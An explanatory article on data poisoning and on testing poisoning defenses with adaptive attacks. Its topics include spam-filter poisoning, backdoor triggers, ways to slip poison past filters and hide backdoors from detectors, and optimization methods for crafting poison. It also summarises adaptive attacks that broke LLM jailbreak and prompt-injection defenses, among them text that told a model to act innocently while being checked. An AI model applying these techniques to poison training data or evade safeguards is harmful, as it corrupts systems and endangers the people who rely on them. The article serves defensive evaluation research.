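# Adaptive Attacks in the Evaluation of Data Poisoning Defenses

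## Data poisoning, the defenses against it, and what an adaptive attack is

Data poisoning means changing or adding training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. It differs from the better-known evasion, or test-time, attack, which leaves the model unchanged and manipulates the inputs it receives after training. Researchers call these inputs adversarial examples. Poisoning became a practical worry once developers began to gather training data from sources they do not control, such as scraped web pages, user uploads and emails that people mark as junk. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers poisoned a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Many defenses have appeared since, and much of the argument about them is over whether anyone who knew how a defense works tried to defeat it.

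### A spam filter that learns from its users' mail

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter that had over 700,000 downloads by 2008, learns from emails labeled spam or ham (legitimate mail). For each word *w* it compares how common the word is in the two piles:

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

Here $s_w$ is the share of training spam that contains the word, and $h_w$ is the share of training ham that does. The program moves the score toward a neutral value for words that are rare in the training data. It then combines the scores of the most informative words into one score for the message and uses two thresholds to classify the message as ham, unsure or spam.

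Suppose a company retrains this filter every week on all the mail its staff receive. Anyone who can email the staff can then add to the training set. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out what an attacker could do with that access alone. The attacker sends junk that the filter will correctly learn as spam, and fills it with words that occur in legitimate mail. For example, if a supplier's name appears in 10 of 2,500 ham emails and in no spam, its raw score is 0. After 100 attack emails that contain the name, $s_w$ is 100/2,600 and the score rises to about 0.91, so the supplier's next message looks like spam.

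*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal as indiscriminate, targeted or backdoor. Researchers have carried out all three on spam filters.

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's overall error. Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter with a "dictionary attack", in which every attack email contains tens of thousands of words. With the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet newsgroups, 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, at which point most users would gain nothing from keeping it on. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that the attack is larger than its 1% share of messages suggests, because the attack emails are so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the original mail.

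A targeted attack changes the prediction on inputs that the attacker picks in advance. For example, a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the names of the rival firm, its products and its employees. Nelson and colleagues tried this focused attack on 20 randomly chosen emails, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target email changed its classification 60% of the time.

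A backdoor is a behavior planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) used a quotation at the foot of an email as the trigger, such as a line by Blaise Pascal. They added it to a tenth of the training spam, relabeled those emails as legitimate and trained a neural network on the data. The poisoned filter then classified 99% to 100% of test spam as legitimate when the quotation was attached. A filter trained on clean data had let through 12% or 25% of the same messages, depending on the quotation. On ordinary mail, the poisoned filter was right 97.9% of the time, slightly more often than the clean one. The test was small (about 157 spam emails), and the attacker also trains the model and gives it to the victim, which takes more power than an outsider who can only send mail would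 have.

The victim can notice a rise in overall error by checking accuracy on ordinary mail, but that check would not reveal the Pascal quotation. Evaluations of targeted and backdoor attacks therefore report both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unmodified test inputs, and attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. A person reading the training mail, however, might wonder why obvious junk with a literary quotation was labeled "ham". Clean-label poison avoids this because each poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a human. The attack emails in the SpamBayes experiments are close to clean-label, since they are spam and are labeled "spam".

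### Four kinds of defense

A filtering defense, also called data sanitization, scores every training example for how anomalous it looks, discards the most anomalous, and passes the rest to an ordinary training procedure. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe a simple version that measures how far each example lies from the average of its class and drops, say, the most distant 5%. The designers of a filter claim that whatever survives it can do little harm. That claim depends on poison looking different from clean data, and on a detector that the defender usually has to fit to data that includes the poison. Koh and colleagues made poison that passed such filters and still raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%, with a poison fraction of 3%. (They define the poison fraction as the number of poisoned examples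 divided by the number of clean ones. Others divide by the combined total, which makes little difference at 3% and a large one at 30%.) Filters have also failed for language models. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built poisoned text that survived 11 data-level defenses, including one that had another model paraphrase every sample, and they report that even a defender who knows exactly how they placed the poison cannot filter it out.

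Robust training leaves the poison in the data and changes how the model learns from it. The defender may ignore the examples with the highest loss, train several models and combine their votes, distort the training images heavily, or clip and add noise to each training update so that no single example has much influence. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) generate fresh poison during training so that the model learns to resist it. Robust training is meant to limit the effect of poison with a tolerable loss of clean accuracy, but that loss is often the main drawback. Nelson and colleagues tried a modest version in SpamBayes, resetting its two thresholds from the data after each retraining. The dictionary attack then never pushed legitimate mail into the spam folder, but almost all real spam landed in "unsure", even when attack emails made up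 just 1% of the inbox.

A certified defense comes with a proof that poison within a stated budget cannot have more than a stated effect. Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the methods that NIST lists, splits the training data into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote at prediction time. An added example lands in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model and narrow the gap between the two leading classes by at most two votes. If the winning class has 150 votes and the runner-up 100, then 24 added examples cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. This is a stronger kind of claim than other defenses make, because the proof covers attackers who know everything about the defense. It is also narrower, because it no longer holds if the attacker exceeds the budget or does something that the proof does not cover.

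A backdoor detector flags poisoned examples, triggered inputs or models that contain a backdoor. Many detectors work on a trained model, which someone else may have supplied. Neural Cleanse, an early one, uses optimization to search for a pattern that reliably makes the model misclassify any input carrying it, because a planted trigger has that effect. Other detectors train a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones, which requires thousands of example models. Some detectors examine the training data instead. Activation Clustering groups training examples by the internal responses they produce in the network and looks for a suspicious cluster. A defender who deletes that cluster before retraining is using the detector as a filter. The claim made for a detector is that it catches backdoors with few false alarms. Removing a backdoor is a separate step, which defenders do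 by pruning or retraining the network. NIST notes that most of these methods assume a fixed trigger pattern, so triggers that vary from input to input pose a problem for them.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack is an existing attack that an evaluator runs unchanged against a new defense. An adaptive attack is one designed to defeat a particular defense, using knowledge of that defense. The SpamBayes work includes a small, clear example of why the difference matters.

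Besides the threshold method, Nelson and colleagues proposed a filter, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). For each incoming email, RONI draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random, trains SpamBayes with and without the email, and counts how many validation messages change from right to wrong. It repeats this five times and averages the counts. The researchers tested RONI on seven variants of the dictionary attack. Every attack email reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. The test was preliminary and included only 120 ordinary spam messages, but on that evidence alone RONI looks like a complete defense.

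Nelson and colleagues then tried the focused attack, and RONI could not tell its emails from ordinary spam. RONI measures damage to mail that the company already has, but the focused attack targets one email that has not arrived yet, so the damage may not show up in the validation messages. The focused attack was not designed to beat RONI, but an attacker who knew how RONI worked and wanted to evade it would look for damage that falls outside the validation sample. RONI's perfect score against dictionary attacks was accurate but did not reveal this weakness.

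Even the dictionary attack could have been adapted. An attacker who knew about the gap between 4.4 and 6.8 could spread the dictionary over many shorter emails, so that each did less harm. Each word would then appear in fewer attack emails, which would weaken the attack. An adaptive test would have to measure whether the attack was still strong enough. Nelson and colleagues noted that their attacks could be changed to evade checks on email size or word distribution, but chose not to pursue that arms race.

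The same reasoning applies beyond spam. Geiping and colleagues observe that, when making the poison, an attacker can also minimize any anomaly measure that a defender uses to filter images. *TraceGuard* (2026), a proposal for filtering poisoned image and text data, makes the same point about each new feature that defenders learn to look for. An attacker might not know which filter is in use, but the usual approach is to assume that they do, following Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule that cryptographers should assume the enemy knows the design. A defense that holds under that assumption will also hold when the attacker knows less, while one that depends on secrecy may fail once somebody publishes or guesses its design.

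### Where the standard came from

Researchers studying adversarial examples reached this view first, after attacks broke a series of defenses. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several defenses that worked by hiding the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change an input. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses whose designers had tested them adaptively rose from near zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

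In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues asked whether better evaluation habits had produced better defenses. They examined thirteen defenses that had passed peer review at three leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented every one. All but two of the original papers had already included adaptive tests.

Tramèr and colleagues' attack on a defense called k-Winners-Take-All shows how a test can mislead. The defense sets all but the *k* largest activations in each layer of a network to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless. Standard attacks then fail, and the model appears robust. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small perturbations of the input and followed it for 100 steps. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes,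 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. The model had also been trained on adversarial examples, and it would have been more robust without the added defense.

In a second case, the designers adapted their attack to the wrong part of the defense. The defense compared a model's output on an image with its output on a noisy copy, on the theory that adversarial images react to noise differently from clean ones. The designers tested it with attacks that averaged over the random noise, but standard attacks tend to produce images that are either more or less fragile under noise than clean images, and the detector catches both. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image from another class and optimized the adversarial image so that the model's output on it matched its output on the clean image. Accuracy fell to 17%, and to 0% when they also averaged over the noise.

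Tramèr et al. (2020) broke thirteen defenses against adversarial examples and found that designers often reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defense, without working out what the new one required. An attack adapted to one defense is no longer adaptive when the defense changes. They concluded that the process of designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defenses. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so their results do not give a failure rate for the field, and they did not claim that the underlying techniques were worthless. The results do show that a paper can report evaluating a defense "against adaptive attacks" even when the test was weak.

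Five years later, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) made the same argument for language models. It examined 12 defenses against jailbreaks, in which users coax a model into producing forbidden content, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party hijacks a model working for someone else. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defenses with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a public competition with more than 500 participants, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

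| Defense | What it does | Result with a fixed attack | Result with an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to screen inputs | Not comparable | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Not comparable | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

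The figures are attack success rates from Nasr and colleagues, who caution against ranking defenses by them because the benchmarks differ. The row for MELON shows the effect of searching for a successful attack separately from the effect of knowing how the defense works. Search against the running system, without knowledge of the defense, reached 76%. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it soon found text that told the model to behave innocently during the second run, and success rose to 95%. They also assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they do not consider a defense secure in any strong sense if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day.

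Later attacks have repeatedly defeated published defenses against poisoning and backdoors, but adaptive testing has been slower to catch on for these defenses than for those against test-time attacks. Geiping and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the principle of adaptive testing, well established for test-time attacks, had not been applied "as rigorously" to data poisoning. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, found that tests against attackers who know the defense are still almost entirely missing. *SAGE* (2026), a recent example, presents a method that finds poison by its similarity to a few verified examples. It discusses how an attacker might respond, by making new poison less like the verified poison or more like the verified clean data, but leaves experiments on both to future work.

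Carelessness is only part of the explanation. An attacker can change the input to a finished classifier and see the effect at once, and can repeat this thousands of times. But poisoned data changes a model only through training, so, as Koh and colleagues point out, calculating how the poison affects the model takes a lot of computation.

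## Setting the threat model: what the attacker knows, controls and may change

An evaluator first has to write down what the attacker may know and do. These assumptions make up the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because nobody can test the defense's claims without it. The claim that a filter "protects against poisoning" is either impossible to refute, since the designer can call any successful attack unfair, or trivial to refute, by replacing the whole training set. A testable claim would be that test error stays below 6% if the attacker adds at most 3% poison. The paper addresses adversarial examples, but this point applies equally to poisoning.

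### What the attacker knows

A poisoner could benefit from knowing the defense algorithm, its thresholds, the model architecture, the training recipe (optimizer, learning rate, regularization and so on), the clean data and the random seed. In an adaptive test, the attacker should by default know all of these except the seed.

Under Kerckhoffs's rule, the attacker knows the defense algorithm, and a test that withheld this knowledge would not be adaptive. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender can keep some things secret, as cryptographers do with keys, if the secret is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can work it out by querying the system. A filtering algorithm does not qualify because it is not easy to replace. Carlini and colleagues also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in earlier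 work to show that some defenses failed even against it, and later regretted not making that purpose clear.

Keeping a filter's threshold secret offers limited protection, even though the defender can change it in seconds. A stricter cutoff discards more clean data, so the plausible range is narrow, and an attacker can leave a margin for a stricter cutoff. An attacker who has the clean data can also estimate the cutoff. When Koh and colleagues fitted their filter's parameters to the clean data once, instead of updating them as the poison changed, their attack on the spam data caused only a few percentage points less test error.

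*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke gradient-hiding defenses, argues that any compelling threat model should at minimum reveal the architecture and training algorithm to the attacker and let the attacker query the model. Some attacks need less information, such as the one in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), which assumes the attacker does not know the victim's learning rate or optimizer. An attack that succeeds without this information is more worrying than one that needs it, but if such an attack fails, a better-informed attacker might still succeed.

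The attacker's access to the clean data is the most debatable assumption. *Weight Poisoning Attacks* tests two settings. In the first, the attacker has the victim's full dataset, which is realistic if the dataset is public and otherwise gives an upper bound on the damage. In the second, the attacker has only a substitute dataset for a similar task in a different domain. An evaluator should start with full access and add the substitute setting when the real data is private, such as a company's emails.

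### The poison comes before the training run

A poisoner has to act before the model is trained, whereas someone attacking a finished model can study it first. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes poisoning as a game that starts with a clean dataset drawn at random. The attacker, who knows this dataset and the defender's algorithm, chooses the poison, and the defender then trains on the clean and poisoned data together. The defender's random seed is used only in this last step, to set the initial weights, the order of the training batches and any noise the defense adds, so the attacker knows the training procedure but not how these random choices will turn out.

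Write $A(D; r)$ for the model that the defended procedure produces from data $D$ with seed $r$, and $H$ for the harm that the attacker wants, such as test error. With clean data $D_c$, the attacker looks for the poison $D_p$ that solves

$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\,H(A(D_c \cup D_p;\, r))\,\big]$$

One set of poison has to do well on average over seeds that the attacker has not seen. An attacker who knew the seed could choose different poison for each seed $r$, and would do at least as well. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), the attacker knows any pretrained starting weights and, where applicable, the training hyperparameters and the clean data, but not the seed, so the attack has to work despite changes in batch order or initialization.

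A defender can easily draw a new random seed, and an attacker cannot extract it before it is drawn. But research code often fixes the seed so that others can reproduce the results. An evaluator who builds poison against that seed and measures success on the same seed has tested a stronger attacker than the threat model describes. Evaluators can do this deliberately as a diagnostic. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) normally hides the state of the random number generator from the attacker, but sometimes fixes the seed to find out whether a defense works mostly because of randomness.

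Whether the poison can depend on the learner's random choices also matters in theory. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) studies an attacker who replaces some training examples to change the prediction on a chosen input. If the random choices are private and the share of the data the attacker can replace shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, accurate learning remains possible for any class of models that is learnable without an attacker. That proof does not cover poison that depends on the random choices. The paper proves a guarantee against this stronger attacker by letting the learner return a predictor from outside the original class.

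The order of moves also changes what "white-box", the usual term for full knowledge, can mean. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses "translucent-box" for an attacker who knows the architecture, the defense and the training algorithm but not the trained weights. This is an intermediate level of knowledge for a test-time attacker, but it is close to the most a poisoner can have when the defender will train the model from scratch, because the weights do not exist yet.

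Moving first puts a data poisoner at a disadvantage. Fawkes, a tool with over 500,000 downloads, alters pictures before their owners post them, so that facial recognition models trained on scraped images will fail to recognize those people. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that each picture is altered once and must then fool every future model. The company training the model can wait for better computer vision, or use Fawkes to make examples and train a model that resists them. An evaluator should therefore assume that the attacker knows the current defense, but cannot be expected to anticipate one that somebody designs after seeing the poison.

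Some systems let an attacker poison the data more than once. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) distinguishes poison present from the start of training from poison added when the defender updates an existing model. If a company retrains its spam filter every week, an attacker can see which messages got through last week before writing the next batch. The threat model should specify whether the attacker can poison the data once or repeatedly.

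### Supplying data or controlling the training

An evaluator should state what the attacker knows separately from what the attacker controls, because papers use "white-box" for attackers with different amounts of control. The attacker in *Gradient Shaping* has white-box knowledge but cannot change the model or the training procedure, and can choose only how much poison to add and when. *SoK* also uses "white-box", but its example is an attacker who plants a backdoor in their own model and releases it to the public.

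Cinà and colleagues distinguish three settings. In training from scratch, the victim trains the model on data collected from sources that an attacker may have tampered with. In fine-tuning, the victim also starts from a pretrained model, often downloaded from an untrusted source. In outsourced training, a third party does everything and returns the model. The victim never learns what data that party actually used, so they cannot filter it. They can only check the model's accuracy on a separate validation set, which would not reveal a backdoor.

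An attacker who controls training can do things that poisoned data alone cannot. For example, they can change the training objective so that the network's internal responses to triggered inputs resemble its responses to clean ones, which hides the backdoor from detectors that look for a difference. If a defense is claimed only to withstand poisoned data, breaking it this way does not refute the claim, but it does show that the defense is unsuitable for vetting downloaded models, and that result is worth publishing in those terms. Conversely, if a designer offers a detector as a check on models from strangers, testing it only with poisoned data makes it look better than it is, because a stranger may have controlled the training.

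### Keeping to the claimed budget

Attackers must also stay within the limits stated for the defense. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense claimed to resist image changes up to a certain size under one measure of size. An attack that uses a different measure may teach researchers something important, but it does not break the defense, which was never claimed to resist it. For poisoning, the corresponding limits are the poison fraction, whether the attacker adds examples or alters existing ones, who assigns the labels, and how far the attacker may change each example.

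The poison fraction can decide the result. The attack in *Certified Defenses* raised test error by 39 percentage points on MNIST-1-7, a set of handwritten ones and sevens, but needed 30% poison. Koh and colleagues used only 3% and could not appreciably affect test error on the same dataset. *Certified Defenses* had already proved that no attack could do much at such low levels against the two filters it studied. It would be wrong to report the result at 30% as a break of a defense that claimed safety at 3%, because it shows only that the defense fails somewhere between the two.

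The threat model also specifies whether the attacker can add or modify examples and choose their labels. *Certified Defenses* lets the attacker add examples but not modify existing ones, on the grounds that many systems constantly collect new data, whereas changing stored data would require breaking into the system first. Koh and colleagues let their attacker choose both the content and the label of each added example, so their attacks do not refute a defense that claims to resist only clean-label poison, for instance because trusted staff label all the data. If the attacker cannot change labels and all the poison has to come from one class, the size of that class limits the poison fraction. *SoK* notes that poisoning every image in one class of CIFAR-100, which has 100 equally large classes of photographs, affects only 1% of the dataset.

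Parity also requires testing adaptive attacks up to the poisoning rate a defense claims to withstand. If a defense claims to withstand 3% poison but its designers tested an adaptive attack only at 1%, its resistance to adaptive attacks above 1% is untested.

### Would a real attacker know this much?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers' overly generous assumptions about attackers have held back practical defenses, because reviewers expect a new defense to be almost perfect against an opponent who rarely exists. One example is a published attack on software that flags hospital staff for opening patient records improperly. The attacker, a nurse or doctor, hides one improper request among others that look legitimate. The attack assumes full access to the detection model, which hospital staff would be unlikely to have, and works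 best with a complete log of everyone's requests. With 30% of the log, the success rate for the disguising requests fell from 100% to 25%. Even 30% of the log is about 24,700 requests a week, while a physician who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140.

Eykholt and colleagues write mainly about test-time attacks, and part of their argument does not apply to poisoning. They stress that an attacker has to probe a model many times and that a defender can notice the probing. A poisoner may not need to probe the defender's model, because a paper may describe the filter and the poisoner can practice on a surrogate, a model they train to stand in for the defender's. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks that don't assume full knowledge use a surrogate.

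The main reply is that assuming full knowledge measures the worst case, whether or not any particular attacker has that knowledge. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure that occurs one time in a billion, while an adversary who looks for the failure may find it.

The objection is still right that a successful attack with full knowledge refutes the claim that the defense holds in the worst case, but does not show that an outsider could repeat it. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) studies a setting where LASSO, a statistical method, selects the relevant features from normally distributed data. It proves that attackers who know the distribution but not the training examples are weaker there than attackers who know both. Hiding the training data can therefore help, although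 the proof covers one method on idealized data. A sensible evaluation reports results for a perfect-knowledge attacker, to estimate the worst case, and for a limited-knowledge attacker with substitute data and models, for realism. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) in effect recommends this by describing both. Koh and colleagues also tested attackers who were wrong about how the defender trains.

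### A threat model for one filter

Suppose a designer proposes a filter for a spam classifier that discards the 5% of emails in each class farthest from the class average, and claims that the filter is safe at a 3% poison fraction. The evaluator can use the Enron dataset from Koh and colleagues' experiments, which has 4,137 training emails represented by word counts. A linear classifier trained on the clean emails misclassifies 2.9% of the test emails. This example counts the filter as safe if the test error does not exceed 6%, about double the clean error.

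| Item | What the evaluator writes down |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the filter in place and up to 3% poison, test error stays at or below 6% |
| Attacker's goal | Raise the error on ordinary mail |
| May change | Add up to 124 emails (3% of the clean set, 2.9% of the combined set), with any content and either label |
| May not change | Existing emails, the filter, the training code or the finished model; word counts must be whole numbers, zero or above |
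| Knows | The distance rule, the 5% cutoff, the type of classifier, the regularization strength, the clean training emails and the test emails |
| Does not know | The defender's random seed |
| Order of moves | The attacker submits all the emails at once; the defender then filters the combined set and trains |
| Computing power | No limit, but the evaluator reports how much the attack used |
| What counts as a break | Average test error above 6% over fresh training runs, with no more than 124 added emails |

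The claim seems plausible because the filter discards about 213 of the 4,261 emails in the combined set, enough to remove all 124 poisoned emails if they are the most distant ones. Under these rules, Koh and colleagues' strongest attack counts as a break because it raised the error to about 24%.

Several entries depend on what the designer claims. Koh and colleagues gave the attacker the test emails because an attacker with a specific aim knows which predictions to corrupt. For an attack on ordinary mail, a stricter evaluator could give the attacker a separate sample and measure the damage on emails the attacker never saw. Koh and colleagues also tuned the regularization strength on clean data and told the attacker the value, but a real defender would have to tune it on data that already contained the poison. If the designer's procedure includes retuning, the test should too. The seed matters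 little for this classifier because exact training has only one solution, but it would matter if the defender trained with a quick, approximate method.

The table also lets the attacker submit emails that would look like nonsense to a person, since a list of word counts need not match any readable sentence. If the designer says that staff read the mail before training, the attacker has to write plausible emails with believable labels. The claim concerns average error, so an attack that blocks one supplier's bid and changes nothing else would not refute it. If the designer wants "safe" to cover that case, the threat model needs a second goal and a second limit.

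## Building the attack: the bilevel problem, its compute cost and cheaper substitutes

Once the threat model is written down, the evaluator has to find the most harmful poison it allows, which in the spam example means choosing 124 emails. If the evaluator chooses them badly, the filter may pass the test only because the attack was weak. Choosing them well is hard because a simple search would have to train a new model for every set of emails it considered.

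### The bilevel problem

Researchers write this search as a bilevel optimization, which is an optimization whose objective depends on the solution of a second one. Leaving out the defense and the random seed for the moment, the problem is

$$\max_{D_p \in \mathcal{C}}\; H\big(\theta^*(D_p)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(D_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

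As before, $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_p$ is the poison and $H$ is the harm that the attacker wants. The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains every poison the threat model permits, such as any set of up to 124 emails with whole-number word counts. The model's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly a model with those weights predicts the label $y$ for the input $x$. In the inner problem, on the right, the defender trains the model in the ordinary way, looking for the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest total loss on all the data. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker chooses $D_p$ and can affect the weights only through that choice.

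The attacker's goal determines $H$. For an indiscriminate attack, $H$ can be the model's loss on clean examples the attacker has set aside. For a targeted attack, it can be the negative of the loss on one chosen input with the wrong label the attacker wants, so that $H$ rises as the model becomes more confident in that label.

There are far too many possible sets of 124 emails to try them all, so the attacker needs a gradient that shows how to improve the current set. By the chain rule, it is

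$$\nabla_{D_p} H = \left(\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial D_p}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta} H$$

One factor in the attacker's gradient is how the harm changes with the weights, which takes one backward pass to compute. The other is how the final weights change with the poison. For linear classifiers and similar models, attackers can derive this from the mathematical conditions that hold when training fully converges. Neural networks rarely converge fully, and their millions of weights make the calculation impractical.

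Even an exact gradient is accurate only for a small step, because changing the poison changes the trained weights. In principle, each outer step therefore needs a new training run. With a neural network, each step needs several runs because the attacker has to average over random seeds.

An attacker can plant a simple backdoor without this search by pasting a fixed pattern onto some training images and relabeling them, which takes almost no computing power. Cinà and colleagues note that such attacks may be less effective and easier to detect than optimized ones. Testing whether a defense holds against a determined attacker therefore usually requires optimizing the poison.

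### What a defense adds

A defense makes the inner problem harder to differentiate. A filter, for example, replaces $D_c \cup D_p$ with $F(D_c \cup D_p)$, the examples it keeps. A small change to a discarded poisoned email usually makes no difference, because the filter still discards it. The gradient for that email is then zero, so the attacker can't use it to bring the email back under the cutoff. The cutoff can also move as the poison changes.

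Robust training can also increase the compute needed to solve the inner problem. If the defender trains ten models on the full data and combines their votes, each outer step takes ten times as much compute. If the defender generates new poison during training, the inner problem contains another optimization problem.

When part of a defense makes the poison hard to optimize, an evaluator can replace that part with something smoother during the search, then restore the original for the final test. This is better than optimizing the poison against an undefended model and testing it on the defended one, which would be a fixed attack. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2022), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues used the smoother replacement on defenses for graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, such as papers by their citations. An attacker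 can poison these networks by adding or deleting links before training.

One of the defenses, SVD-GCN, replaces the table of links with a simplified version that keeps only its broadest patterns, which removes many planted links. The gradient through this step is too unstable to be much use. Mujkanovic and colleagues reasoned that links that fit the broad patterns would survive, so during their search they replaced the simplification with a fixed weight for each possible link, based on how well it fitted. They tested the resulting poison on the original defense. On a standard citation dataset, changing a number of links equal to 2.5% of the total reduced accuracy to 24%.

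### Differentiating through a few training steps

Gradient descent is a sequence of simple calculations, so an attacker can differentiate through it like any other calculation. Consider a model with a single weight $\theta$ that predicts $\theta x$. The weight is currently 1, and the poisoned example has input $x_p$ and label 0. With squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x_p)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step gives

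$$\theta_1 = 1 - 0.1\,x_p^2$$

With $x_p = 1$ the new weight is 0.9, and with $x_p = 1.1$ it is 0.879. The derivative at $x_p = 1$ is $-0.2$, so an attacker who wants a smaller weight should increase $x_p$. Differentiating through a whole training run, which researchers call unrolling, repeats this calculation for every step and combines the results.

Unrolling a full training run takes too much memory, because the calculation works backward from the final weights and uses the weights from every earlier step. For a network with 10 million weights, one copy takes about 40 megabytes, so storing a copy for each of 80,000 steps would take 3.2 terabytes.

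Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided storing the weights by running the training in reverse. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, an attacker can recover each earlier set of weights from the next one. Their method trains for a limited number of steps, measures the harm, and works back through those steps, adding up the effect of the poisoned example. It then moves the example in the most harmful direction. They stopped training after 60 to 200 steps, assuming that an unfinished run still gives a usable gradient. The running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. However, the method still repeats this shortened training for every update to the poisoned example, and it optimizes one example at a time.

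The attack worked on simple models, almost doubling a linear classifier's error on handwritten digits with less than 6% poison. Muñoz-González and colleagues then tried it on a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, using 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. The network's error rose slightly, but not significantly, while the same attack on a linear classifier raised the error from 2% to 4.3%. Poison made for the linear classifier had no effect on the network. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that deep networks might be more resilient to poisoning, at least in this simple case with less than 1% poison.

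Another possible explanation was that the attack was too weak. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, showed that clean-label poison could control what a deep network trained from scratch predicts for a chosen image. They unrolled only two steps from the current weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta_1)$$

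Here $L$ is the training loss on the clean and poisoned data, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The attacker adjusts the poison so that the model with weights $\theta_2$ comes closer to misclassifying the target, and repeats this from many starting weights. Huang and colleagues argue that a short unroll captures most of the gradient, that numerical errors accumulate over a longer one, and that an exact gradient for one training run would overfit the poison to that run. In their experiments, one step was not enough, and two to nine steps worked about equally well.

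Huang and colleagues altered 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, changing each only slightly. The attack made networks misclassify a chosen image as the attacker wanted in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Making the 500 images took about 6 GPU-hours with a small six-layer network. When they tried to raise the overall error instead, it rose by only a few percentage points, so their work does not overturn the earlier result for indiscriminate attacks.

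Looking only two steps ahead also makes the attack's progress hard to judge. In one test, the loss the attacker was minimizing stopped improving after about 25 updates and never reached the level at which the target would, on average, be misclassified two steps later. Yet when Huang and colleagues trained new networks on poison saved at different stages, the poison kept getting more effective for up to 200 updates. An evaluator who watched only the attacker's loss could have abandoned a working attack. Unexpectedly, making 5,000 poisoned images and using a random 500 of them also worked better than making only 500.

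The computation required grows quickly with the size of the network and the dataset. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated that MetaPoison takes as much computation as about 8,900 epochs, or passes through the training data. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet, which has more than a million images, would take over 500 GPU-days for one ResNet-18, a common image network.

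### Matching the target's gradient

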